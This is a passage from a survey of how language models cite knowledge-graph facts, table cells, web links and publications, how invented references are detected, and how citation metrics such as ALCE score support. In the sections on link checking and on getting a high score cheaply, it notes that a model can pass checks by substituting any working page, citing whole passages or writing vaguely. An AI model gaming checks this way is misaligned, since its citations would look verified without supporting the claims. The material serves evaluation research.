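| ChatGPT | 94.8 | 29.9 | 49.0 | 37.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 78.9 | 14.9 | 19.4 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 71.7 | 10.5 | 43.7 | 16.9 |
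| LLaMA-7B | 70.2 | 7.7 | 41.1 | 13.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 59.0 | 14.9 | 16.8 | 15.8 |

Of every 100 facts that GPT-4 cited, about 98 were in the graph, and 36 of those were on the list of needed facts. The best model of 2023 could thus already copy a record accurately almost always. The smaller models often made errors, though some may have been formatting mistakes, because a citation with a missing or misspelled part scores zero. GPT-4 had lower recall than ChatGPT because it wrote shorter answers with fewer citations.

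Li and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on retrieval. They gave ChatGPT the right graphs for each question, then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, and 80% of them with irrelevant ones. Recall fell from 57.1 to 42.5 at the first step and kept falling almost linearly, since a model can't cite a fact it never received. Precision fell much less, so the model must have ignored many of the irrelevant facts.

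The size of that first drop is uncertain. Li and colleagues report the same two recall figures for another experiment, in which they removed a single needed fact, so one pair may be a copying error. Their real retrieval system found the right graph 75.9% of the time, and ChatGPT's recall with it was 49.0, higher than the simulation would predict. Either way, a developer whose system cites too few facts should check retrieval before rewriting the prompt.

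### Checking the evidence with a query

Much of the trouble with KaLMA's precision and recall comes from comparing every answer with one fixed list of facts. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), which is about training agents to retrieve evidence from a knowledge graph, uses a more flexible test. Each question comes with a formal version written as a database query. A set of triples supports the answer if running the query on those triples alone returns the right answer:

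correct answer ∈ query(question, cited triples)

Suppose the question is where Artemisia's father was born. The triples "Artemisia, father, Orazio" and "Orazio, place of birth, Pisa" pass because the query can follow them from Artemisia to her father to his birthplace. The second triple contains the answer but fails on its own because it doesn't connect Orazio to Artemisia. Any other set of triples that leads to Pisa would also pass.

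This test shows whether the evidence is sufficient, but a model could usually add irrelevant triples and still pass. The test also needs a formal query for each question, which benchmarks can supply but an assistant's users don't.

A model given the right triples can still write an inaccurate sentence. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tested how faithfully models turn triples into text, using two other models as judges. Its figures appear to be error rates, since they are close to zero for single triples and rise as more are added. For GPT-5 mini, the two judges' results were 3.7% and 1.5% with one triple, and 11.3% and 3.4% with five. The results for five triples differ by a factor of about three, so the trend is more informative than the exact numbers. It suggests that sentences built from several triples need closer checking than those built from one.

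A triple also lacks most of what a scholarly reference contains. In *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, Silvello (2026) gives the example "aspirin, treats, headache". This triple has no author or date, and citing the whole knowledge graph instead would lump together millions of separate claims. A reader would want to know whether the fact came from a journal article, an expert or an automatic inference. Silvello writes that the question of how models should cite graph facts remains unaddressed. This is slightly overstated, because KaLMA got models to cite individual facts, but its citations omit where Wikidata got the fact and which version of Wikidata the system used.

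### Citing cells in a table

A table cell can be written as a triple, with the row as the entity, the column name as the relation and the contents as the value. *Beyond Linearization* (2026) describes a system that rewrites tables this way. One test question asks for the date of the first departure. Given the table in LaTeX, a model answered January 3, 2004, a date from a column of notes. When the table was rewritten as triples, the model gave the correct date, February 27, 2004, from the "departure date" column.

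Deciding which cells an answer should cite is harder. *TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of cells sufficient to derive the answer. In its example, a table gives the cost, efficiency and scalability of four renewable energy sources. The question asks for the most efficient source that costs at most 50 per megawatt-hour and scores at least 3 for scalability. The answer is wind power, with an efficiency of 30–45%. The efficiency figure alone doesn't show that wind meets the two conditions, so the citation should also include its cost and scalability cells. Strictly, a reader would also need cells from the other rows to rule out hydropower, which is more efficient but too expensive.

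TraceBack starts from a finished answer. A language model selects the relevant columns, writes a filter that keeps the relevant rows, and splits the question into smaller ones, such as which sources are cheap enough. It then finds the cells that answer each small question and links them to phrases in the answer. Anvekar and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on about 1,500 questions for which people had marked the right cells. ToTTo and FetaQA use Wikipedia tables, and AITQA uses airlines' annual reports. The methods below all used GPT-4o, and each entry gives precision, then recall:

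| Method | ToTTo | FetaQA | AITQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a few examples | 15% / 10% | 27% / 18% | 2% / 4% |
| Search for relevant rows, then prompt | 40% / 37% | 52% / 46% | 32% / 67% |
| TraceBack | 74% / 67% | 90% / 79% | 52% / 95% |

Splitting the question helped on all three sets, but narrowing the table down first did not. Skipping the narrowing step raised precision on the airline reports from 52% to 86% and lowered recall by only two points. Anvekar and colleagues call this a slight improvement and still recommend the step, but a developer working with financial tables is probably better off without it.

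Some older results on table citation were scored against poor labels. Anvekar and colleagues inspected 500 examples from each of the two Wikipedia datasets used in an earlier benchmark, TabCite, and found errors in 22% of the labels from ToTTo and 55% of those from FetaQA. For a question about the films in which Pooja Ramachandran played Cathy, the labels include the two correct films but also *Pizza*, in which she played someone else. A model that cites exactly the right cells gets a low recall score against labels like these.

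### Right answer, wrong cell

Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ViTaB-A*, made the task easier by giving models the question and the correct answer, so that they only had to name the supporting cells. In a separate test, the models had to answer the questions themselves. The main results cover four open models with about four billion parameters each. Averaged over models and prompts, they were:

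| Table format | Questions answered correctly | Accuracy in citing cells |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown (plain text with columns) | 55% | 26% |
| JSON (nested text used by software) | 55% | 1% |
| Image | 49% | 34% |

The models could evidently read JSON, since they answered as many questions from it as from Markdown. But they couldn't turn a position in JSON into a spreadsheet coordinate such as B3, which the prompts required for every format. Asking for row and column names instead might work better, because those are already in the text.

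Alqurnawi and colleagues found that models identified rows much more accurately than columns (72% against 30% in Markdown). Anvekar and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. On ToTTo, its precision was 93% for columns and 17% for rows. The results may differ because Alqurnawi and colleagues labeled the rows and columns of every table, so the models could read a row's number without counting down to it. Labeling rows takes little work, and developers should do it even if it doesn't explain the difference.

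Larger models also cite the wrong cells for correct conclusions. *Table-Text Alignment* (Ho, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether tables in scientific papers supported or refuted a claim, and which cells showed this. GPT-4o scored 88 out of 100 on verdicts but only 32 on choosing cells. The best model at choosing cells, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, scored 51. Two human annotators scored 78 against each other, so about 78 is a more realistic target than 100. Some cells marked wrong may have been another valid way to check the claim. The test had only 372 claims, and GPT-4o was given only 100 of them.

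### Results from newer models

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents that averaged 41 pages. The models had to draw a box around each piece of evidence on the page. The researchers identified the key evidence by hiding one element at a time and noting which ones a strong model needed. Tables made up 22% of the key evidence, and text most of the rest.

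An answer passed only if it was right and its citations were good enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 76% of the time, GPT-5.4 59% and the best open model, a version of Qwen3-VL, 22.5%. Qwen3.6-Plus had one of the highest average grades for its answers, 86 out of 100, but passed only 17.5% of the time. Between 35% and 52% of failures were correct answers that cited evidence from the wrong page or the wrong element, while at most 5% were due to citation boxes that were in roughly the right place but imprecise. However, a whole table counts as one element in this test, so a model can pass by pointing to a table with hundreds of cells.

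Models released since then are better at finding information in tables. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 requests from professionals, each with a complete spreadsheet or data file. The requests didn't require citations, but for 39 of them the answer had to include every item that met some condition and no others, as a good set of citations should. Gemini 4 Argon met all the requirements in 38.3% of attempts, 28 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 30.3%, and the median was 19.3%.

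In one task about rental agreements, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 left out three tenancies that qualified only because of a break clause. The clauses were on a separate sheet, and a filter hid one of them. These tasks are harder than everyday work, since each began with something that AI models had already failed at, and an attempt fails if it misses one of about eleven requirements. But a model can't cite a row it overlooks, and checking the citations it did give would not reveal the omission.

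### Citing the result of a database query

Often the answer isn't in any single cell. Suppose someone asks how many paintings by Artemisia a museum owns. A model with access to the museum's database might write this (invented) query and get the answer 4:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM paintings
WHERE artist = 'Artemisia Gentileschi';
```

The number 4 may not be stored anywhere in the database, so the query is the natural thing to cite. Anyone with access can rerun it, which is a stronger check than most citations allow. But the reader also has to check what the query does. If the museum recorded a fifth painting under "A. Gentileschi", the query misses it, and rerunning it gives the same wrong number.

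The database can also change. If the museum buys another painting next year, the same query returns 5 and the old answer looks false. Silvello suggests linking citations to a saved version of the data or to the query that produced the result. For a database that changes, a useful citation needs both. Silvello knows of no current language-model system that properly cites the specific part of a dataset it used, and finds that tests of data citation are largely missing. He still considers data citation the easiest part of the problem to solve, because the system already has the data when it answers. The museum's software could save the query, the time and the matching rows when the query runs, without relying on the model to record them.

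## Checking that the cited source exists

A link or reference in a finished answer usually comes without a log of database queries, so someone has to look up the source to check that it exists. Software can do most of this work, but a failed search is hard to interpret. The source may be invented, deleted or absent from the index, or the citation may be misspelled.

### Checking a web link

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, wrote a small program called urlhealth that checks links like this:

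1. Request the page. The server replies with a code, which is 200 if the page opens.
2. If the code is 404 ("not found"), look up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages.
3. If the archive has a copy from any date, label the link dead. The page existed once.
4. If the archive has no copy, label the link as probably invented.
5. If the server gives any other reply, label the link unknown. A code of 403, for example, often means that the site blocks automated visitors.

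Lookups that fail temporarily need a second try. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), the first check of citations to medical papers overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold because it counted refusals from busy servers as missing records.

A link can also open the wrong page. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a conference paper that cites a nonexistent article about AI for language learning. The link opens a real paper about a text encoder called CANINE. The program by Rao and colleagues would label that link live, so a careful check also compares the page's title with the cited one.

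### How many links have no archive record

Rao and colleagues ran two large tests. The first used DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English for which other researchers had already collected answers. Rao and colleagues analyzed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two were deep research agents, and the other eight answered after a single round of searching. These are the results for seven of the ten, all of them older models by now:

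| System | Links | Did not open | No archive record | Archived but dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
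| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Across the ten systems, 3% to 13% of links had no archive record. The paper reports 53,090 links in this test, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes systems that the researchers left out.

The last two columns separate dead links, whose pages once existed, from invented ones, although both look the same to a user. Out of every 1,000 links from OpenAI's deep research agent, 101 did not open. The archive had no record of 35 of these, and the other 66 (about 65%) were dead. For Google's agent, only 28% of the broken links were dead. A developer can reduce dead links by using a more up-to-date search index, and invented ones by letting the model cite only addresses that the software has fetched.

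Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than single-search systems (10.7% vs. 4.8%). But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links, and OpenAI's agent invented links less often than six of the eight single-search systems. The conclusion therefore depends on Google's agent, and the two agents' rates differ more than the two groups' rates do.

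For the second test, the researchers asked three models with web search to answer questions from ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 written by specialists in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 links the models gave, 8.2% did not open. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Business had the lowest rate of any field (5.4%) and theology the highest (11.4%). Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

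These figures count dead and invented links together. The researchers took the links from the source lists that each company's search tool returned, rather than from the answers, so the model may never have cited some of them. The second test is better evidence about the state of search indexes than about fabrication.

### Is 3 to 13% a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues' rates of invented links may be too high, although they call them "conservative lower bounds". According to their own note on the method, it counts a real page's address as invented if the page disappears before the Wayback Machine saves it. Suppose 100 links are broken, of which 40 are invented and 60 once led to real pages. If the archive saved only 45 of those pages, the method reports 55 invented links.

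The researchers argue that their figure is a lower bound because they left out ambiguous cases, mainly pages that returned a 403 code. To check these, they opened 600 ambiguous links in a real browser. About 89% belonged to working sites, as did 99.7% of those with 403 codes, so leaving them out can't have hidden many invented links. An invented link can also be missed if the archive saved an error page at an address that never worked, but the researchers consider this effect small.

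The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than reported. A system that cites many obscure pages, or pages in a language the archive covers poorly, will look worse than it is.

### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues then gave the three models from the second test urlhealth as a tool and had them answer 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The models could test their links, replace the broken ones and test again. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

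This is a large improvement for a program of 83 lines, though "under 1%" is a little low. For GPT-5.1, the paper's detailed results list 0.6% of links as dead and another 1.8% as probably invented. These results may include links that the model proposed and later dropped, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The status of 10% to 20% of each model's links also remained unknown. If about a tenth of those were dead, as in the browser test, another 1% to 2% of all links would be broken.

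The checker only helps if the model acts on its results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the checker had already rejected, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links did not work. A model can also pass the check by replacing a broken link with any page that opens. The experiment did not test whether the replacements supported the claims.

### Checking a reference to a publication

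A reference without a link takes more work, because the checker has to find the publication first:

1. Split the reference into its parts: title, authors, year, journal or conference, and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication).
2. If there is an identifier, look it up and see whether it leads to the cited title.
3. Search for the title in a scholarly index such as OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, and find the closest match.
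4. Compare the authors, year and journal, allowing for initials and for papers that appeared online a year before a journal published them.
5. If nothing matches, search the web, and have a person look before anyone calls the reference invented.

Exact matching of titles would fail on every typing error, so software measures how close two titles are. Sakai and colleagues used this formula:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer title

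"Edits" counts character changes, as in RARR's preservation score. Sakai and colleagues flagged a reference if no title in the index scored 0.9 or more. The title "Attention Is All You Need" has 25 characters. If a reference gives it as "Attention Is All We Need", the distance is three edits and the score is 0.88, so the software flags a real paper. "Attention Is All You Needed" scores 0.93 and passes. An invented title that differs from a real one by a single short word can also pass, so the other fields matter too.

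Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, require every field to agree. Each comparison gives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and the system multiplies them:

verdict = title × authors × identifier × venue × year

If any score is zero, the overall verdict is zero and the system labels the reference fake. The system searches the web first and tries Google Scholar and publishers' pages only if that fails. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a language model compares each reference with the records from a search.

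Under this rule, a citation to a real paper counts as "fake" if it gives the wrong conference name. The rule is useful to an editor who wants a clean reference list, but it doesn't separate fabrication from carelessness.

Shi and colleagues tested citation checkers on two sets of references. The first contained 3,586 clean records and 2,500 fakes, made by changes such as replacing a word in a title, adding an author or altering a DOI. The second had 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones, all as they appeared in real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 scored an F1 of 0.955 on the first set and 0.331 on the second, where it caught 78% of the faulty references but also rejected 48% of the correct ones. It had rejected none of the clean records in the first set.

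The researchers argue that their artificial fakes are realistic because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72% of the fakes in both sets. But it wrongly rejected 17% of the genuine references in the first set and 47% in the second. Real reference lists are evidently much messier than the clean records, and a checker tested only on clean records may be nearly useless in practice.

The system built by Shi and colleagues did best on the real manuscripts. It caught 95% of the faulty references and wrongly rejected 5% of the correct ones. At those rates, if only 10 of 1,000 references were fake, the system would flag about 60, and about 50 of those would be genuine, so a person would still need to review the flagged references.

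### Invented references in published papers

Early chatbots often invented references. Rao and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for literature on 42 topics. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the cited works did not exist, compared with 18% with GPT-4. The invented articles always named a real journal as their source. In another early test, ChatGPT gave Alkaissi and McFarlane five references on a medical topic, all with made-up titles. When they asked again, it repeated the titles but changed the years.

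Researchers who write with such tools can catch these references before publishing, so tests of chatbots don't measure how many end up in print. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles.

Software matched 95.1% of the titles to Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex on the first try. The researchers then removed references to things like news stories and repaired titles that the software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. A search of Google Scholar accounted for some of those. The rest still included obscure but real works, so Zhao and colleagues did not treat every unmatched reference as invented. They used the rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline for ordinary errors:

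estimated fabrication rate = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before ChatGPT

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 references matched nothing in 2022 and 14 did in 2025. The estimate would be the difference, 4 in 1,000, but it wouldn't identify which 4. The study uses a regression based on this idea. By August 2025, the estimated rate was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mostly covers the social sciences and law.

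Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued until December. Almost two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the researchers had examined one paper in ten and apparently scaled up the result. "Around 150,000" would better reflect what they know.

Any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match would also raise the estimate. But the timing fits with AI use, and estimated fabrication was higher in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing. Other errors lower the estimate. The study checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts a title if several papers cite it, even when nobody can find the work. An invented reference that other authors copy can therefore go uncounted, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such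 entries in Google Scholar.

Most papers with fabricated references contain only a few among many real ones, which makes the fabricated ones hard for reviewers to spot. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and estimated that 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

Sakai and colleagues looked for invented references in all 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 295 of these contained an invented reference. The number rose from 20 papers (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. The real figures are probably higher, since the software looked mainly at references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv.

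Nine in ten flagged papers were thus false alarms, usually because the software had misread a reference. But the share of papers with an invented reference rose from 5% among those with a single flag to 77% among those with four or more. Sakai and colleagues warn against punishing authors automatically, because an author may have copied the false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model.

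### Invented cases in court

Invented citations became widely known through the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten invented cases and a $5,000 fine in that entry. The database had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the count depends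 on judges noticing. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a study of millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 that found no spike in invalid case citations, so invented cases may have been few compared with ordinary mistakes.

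### Real sources in the wrong place

As invented sources become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors involve real sources. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit in which the defendants complained about invented quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer, who had used AI to revise the brief, filed a corrected version without the quotation marks. The cited cases were real, but the corrected version still described them inaccurately.

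Jeong measured both kinds of error in the same set of citations, using OpenBioRQ, a collection of 12,553 unanswered medical research questions. Jeong gave models ten tools for searching databases of papers, drugs and clinical trials, then checked 4,863 citations from three models: GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. About 35 of the citations (0.7%) pointed to sources that did not exist. Most of those apparently came from GLM-5.1, which sometimes wrote clinical trial registration numbers from memory.

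A language model then read the title and abstract of each real source and judged whether it supported the claim. It rejected 15.9% of the citations, and a second model rejected 10.6%. People without medical training rejected fewer in a sample they checked, so the exact rate is uncertain. By either model's count, though, real sources that didn't support the claim were far more common than invented ones.

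Search tools probably explain much of the difference from the early ChatGPT tests, because a model that has just retrieved a record can copy its number. But fabrication still hasn't disappeared everywhere. Jeong cites a 2026 study of mathematical writing, ResearchMath, in which almost 54% of references were invented.

In one of Jeong's examples, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease and gave an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, but the identifier belonged to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine. The identifier would pass any test of whether the source exists, although a program that compared the paper's title with the name of the trial could have caught the error.

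## Measuring whether the source supports the sentence

Anyone who opens an eye study can see that it doesn't support a claim about a vaccine. Most cases are harder to judge, and a developer who wants to compare two systems needs verdicts on thousands of citations. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the job with ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions with a scoring procedure that later researchers have used, amended and criticized. (Tianyu Gao led this work. The Gao behind RARR is Luyu Gao.)

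In ALCE, a system answers a question and cites up to three passages of about 100 words each for every sentence. TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters used in place of a human reader, then outputs 1 if the cited passages entail the sentence and 0 otherwise.

### Recall and precision in ALCE

The procedure needs only that one tool:

1. Split the answer into sentences and list the passages that each sentence cites.
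2. For recall, join a sentence's cited passages into one text. The sentence scores 1 if this text entails it. It scores 0 if the text doesn't, or if the sentence has no citation.
3. For precision, look at each citation separately. If its sentence scored 0 for recall, the citation scores 0 too. Otherwise it scores 1 unless it is irrelevant.
4. Average the sentence scores to get the answer's recall, and the citation scores to get its precision.

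A citation c, from the set C attached to sentence s, is irrelevant if it fails to entail the sentence alone and the others manage without it:

entails(c, s) = 0 and entails(C without c, s) = 1

Take the three passages about Artemisia Gentileschi from the sample prompt. P1 gives her birth in Rome, P2 says that her father taught her, and P3 gives her entry into the Florentine academy in 1616. A model writes "Artemisia was born in Rome and joined the artists' academy in Florence in 1616" and cites all three. Together they entail the sentence, so recall is 1. The citations then score as follows:

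| Citation | Does it entail the sentence alone? | Do the other two entail it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (birth in Rome) | No | No, the birthplace is missing | 1 |
| P2 (taught by her father) | No | Yes | 0 |
| P3 (academy in 1616) | No | No, the academy is missing | 1 |

Precision is 2/3. P1 and P3 are both necessary, and P2 is idle.

Some redundant citations keep their full score. A passage that contains both facts in the sentence entails it on its own, so it scores 1 whatever else the model cites. Gao and colleagues intended this, because people often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

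The formula does worse with passages that partly overlap. Suppose the sentence cites two pages that give only the birthplace and one that gives only the academy. The formula counts each birthplace page as irrelevant because the other can replace it, so precision drops to 1/3, even though the sentence needs one of them. The underlying flaw, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method can't detect when a passage supports only part of a sentence.

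ALCE matched human raters' judgments on 85.1% of sentences for recall and 77.6% of citations for precision. The raters agreed with ALCE on about two thirds of the citations it marked as irrelevant. Averages over many answers matched much better, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. For ChatGPT's answers to one set of factual questions, recall was 75.3% according to ALCE and 74.7% according to the raters. ALCE is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular citation is good.

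### The direction of entailment

KaLMA, the knowledge-graph task from 2023, has a score for text-citation alignment, meaning whether a citation matches the sentence it is attached to. Li and colleagues used the same TRUE model as ALCE but swapped its inputs. In ALCE, the source has to entail the sentence. In KaLMA, the sentence has to entail the cited fact. The two tests can give opposite results, as these invented examples show:

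| Sentence | Cited fact | KaLMA: sentence entails fact | ALCE: source entails sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a painter born in Rome who trained in Paris. | place of birth: Rome | Pass | Fail |
| She was born in Italy. | place of birth: Rome | Fail | Pass |
| She was born in Rome. | place of birth: Rome | Pass | Pass |

In the first row, KaLMA accepts the citation because the sentence contains the birthplace, but a reader who follows the citation will find nothing in the triple about painting or Paris. In the second row, a good citation fails because "Italy" doesn't imply "Rome".

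A practical reason for KaLMA's direction is that a triple holds one fact while a sentence often holds several, so a single triple will rarely entail the whole sentence. ALCE avoids this problem by joining all the cited sources before the recall test, and KaLMA could join triples in the same way.

GPT-4 had the highest alignment score, 92.0%, and ChatGPT scored 84.5%. The open models ranged from 46.9% for Alpaca-7B to 66.9% for Vicuna-13B. GPT-4's accuracy in copying facts from the graph was higher than its alignment score, so it sometimes attached a genuine fact to the wrong sentence. The alignment score measures whether the cited fact appears in the sentence, so it is a poor measure of how much of the sentence has support.

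Li and colleagues also had people judge 100 sentence-citation pairs from each of three models:

| Model | Automatic alignment | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 84.5% | 82.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 66.9% | 64.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | 47.8% | 45.5% |

The averages are close, but the raters' instructions used the same direction. Raters had to decide whether the sentence contains the given knowledge, which the instructions treated as equivalent to the knowledge supporting the sentence. In one worked example, the sentence gives the dates and places of Stephen Crane's birth and death, the cited fact is only his date of birth, and the answer given as correct is 1, for "support". The human check therefore suggests that TRUE can detect whether a sentence contains a fact. It can't show that the alignment score measures support, because the raters never judged that separately.

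The sample input that Li and colleagues print shows a smaller problem. The sentence says that Hertwig was a professor at the University of Jena, and the fact appears as "employer: University of Jena", without a name. A fact about one Hertwig brother could therefore be accepted as support for a sentence about the other.

KaLMA's direction is still good at catching citations that are unrelated to the sentence or contradict it. The sentence that gives Artemisia's birth year as 1593 and cites a record with 1596 should fail. A developer whose system cites triples can run both tests, checking the joined triples against the sentence to measure support and the sentence against each triple to find stray citations.

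### Getting a high score cheaply

Gao and colleagues tested how high copying would score on citation quality by returning the first retrieved passage as the answer and citing it. Citation recall and precision were both 99.4%, compared with roughly 73% for ChatGPT. Using only the passage's first two sentences gave 98.7% on both. Citation scores alone would not reveal the weaknesses of these answers, but ALCE's other measures do. The whole passage scored badly for fluency, partly because it was much longer than a human answer, and the two sentences contained only 19% of the expected short answers, compared with 40% for ChatGPT.

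Citing every passage raises recall because the combined text is more likely to include the one needed. Precision penalizes this. If a sentence cites five passages and one of them contains everything it needs, the other four are irrelevant and precision is 1/5. But precision counts citations regardless of their length. A model that cites one 300-page document for every sentence could get a perfect score on both measures, provided the grader could read that much, and the reader would still have to search 300 pages.

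Vague writing also helps a model score well, because "Artemisia was a painter" is much easier to support than a sentence with two dates and a city. Under KaLMA's alignment test, a model can even add unsupported claims to a sentence without lowering the score, because the sentence still entails the cited fact.

A system's score can also benefit from the grader's mistakes without anyone intending it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest ALCE recall. On the factual questions, recall rose by 8.6 percentage points according to ALCE but by only 4.6 according to human raters. On questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", it rose by 10.2 points according to ALCE and 8.9 according to human raters. The answers improved, but some of the measured gain came from picking answers that TRUE wrongly accepted. Anyone who selects or trains a system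 with one grader should evaluate it with a different grader or with human raters.

### Sentences, claims and partial support

ALCE scores each sentence as a whole, so a sentence with four supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 0. The alternative is to score each claim separately. Suppose the first sentence of an answer makes four claims, three of which the sources support, and the second and last sentence makes one supported claim. Recall is 1/2 by sentence and 4/5 by claim. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know the unit to interpret either one.

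Splitting a sentence into claims also helps measure citation precision. *ALiiCE* (2024), which proposes a claim-by-claim version of these scores, gives an example of a sentence with two cited passages, one supporting the whole sentence and the other only its second claim. ALCE scores the second passage as irrelevant, though it is a reasonable source for that claim. Each claim also needs fewer passages, whereas ALCE's joined passages can be too long for the entailment model to process in full.

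The choice of scoring formula can change how models rank. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same answers with ALCE's formulas and with a revised set. GPT-3.5's precision was 39.5% with ALCE's formulas and 72.3% with the revised ones. Among the seven models tested without extra training, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from first place to sixth, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from sixth to first.

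But splitting adds a step that can go wrong. "It establishes the concept of inertia" means little without the previous sentence, and a careless split produces many such fragments. To avoid these errors, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) kept sentences whole when they checked long research reports in *DeepFact*. They gave their graders the full report as context and failed a sentence if any part of it failed.

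A third label, for partial support, keeps some of the detail without splitting the sentence. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT was poor at recognizing partial support, but newer models seem able to do it. Zhang and colleagues, who tested quotations from clinical guidelines, had two people label 70 pairs of claims and quotations as fully supported, partially supported or neither. The two people agreed on 64 pairs. The LLM judge, a small DeepSeek model, agreed with the first person on 64 pairs and with the second on 62.

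Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which removes it:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge and the first person agreed in 64 of 70 cases, or 0.914. Given how often each used the three labels, random labeling would produce agreement of about 0.396. Kappa is therefore (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396), or 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

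The judge was stricter in all 14 cases where it disagreed with one of the two people, so the rates of full support that Zhang and colleagues report are probably a little low.

An LLM judge can also be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims from long answers against the cited sources. The judge agreed with them 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported, and it was more lenient than they were in 85% of the disagreements. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge an easier task, comparing each claim with a short quotation, which may explain much of the difference. No standard correction exists for an LLM judge's bias, since even the direction of the bias varies between studies.

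### Sentences that need no citation

ALCE gives every sentence without a citation a recall score of 0. Gao and colleagues considered this harmless because almost all the sentences in their models' answers needed a citation. For *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators identify where the content of each sentence in 1,200 answers came from. The retrieved passages were the source for 87.0% of the sentences. Another 9.3% followed from earlier sentences in the answer, 3.1% came from the model's own knowledge, and 0.6% repeated the question.

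One sentence in the second group concludes that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories, a number the model calculated from figures it had already given. Another reads "I cannot find an answer from your documents." ALCE would give that sentence 0 for recall, so a model that admits a gap gets a lower score than one that finds something to cite.

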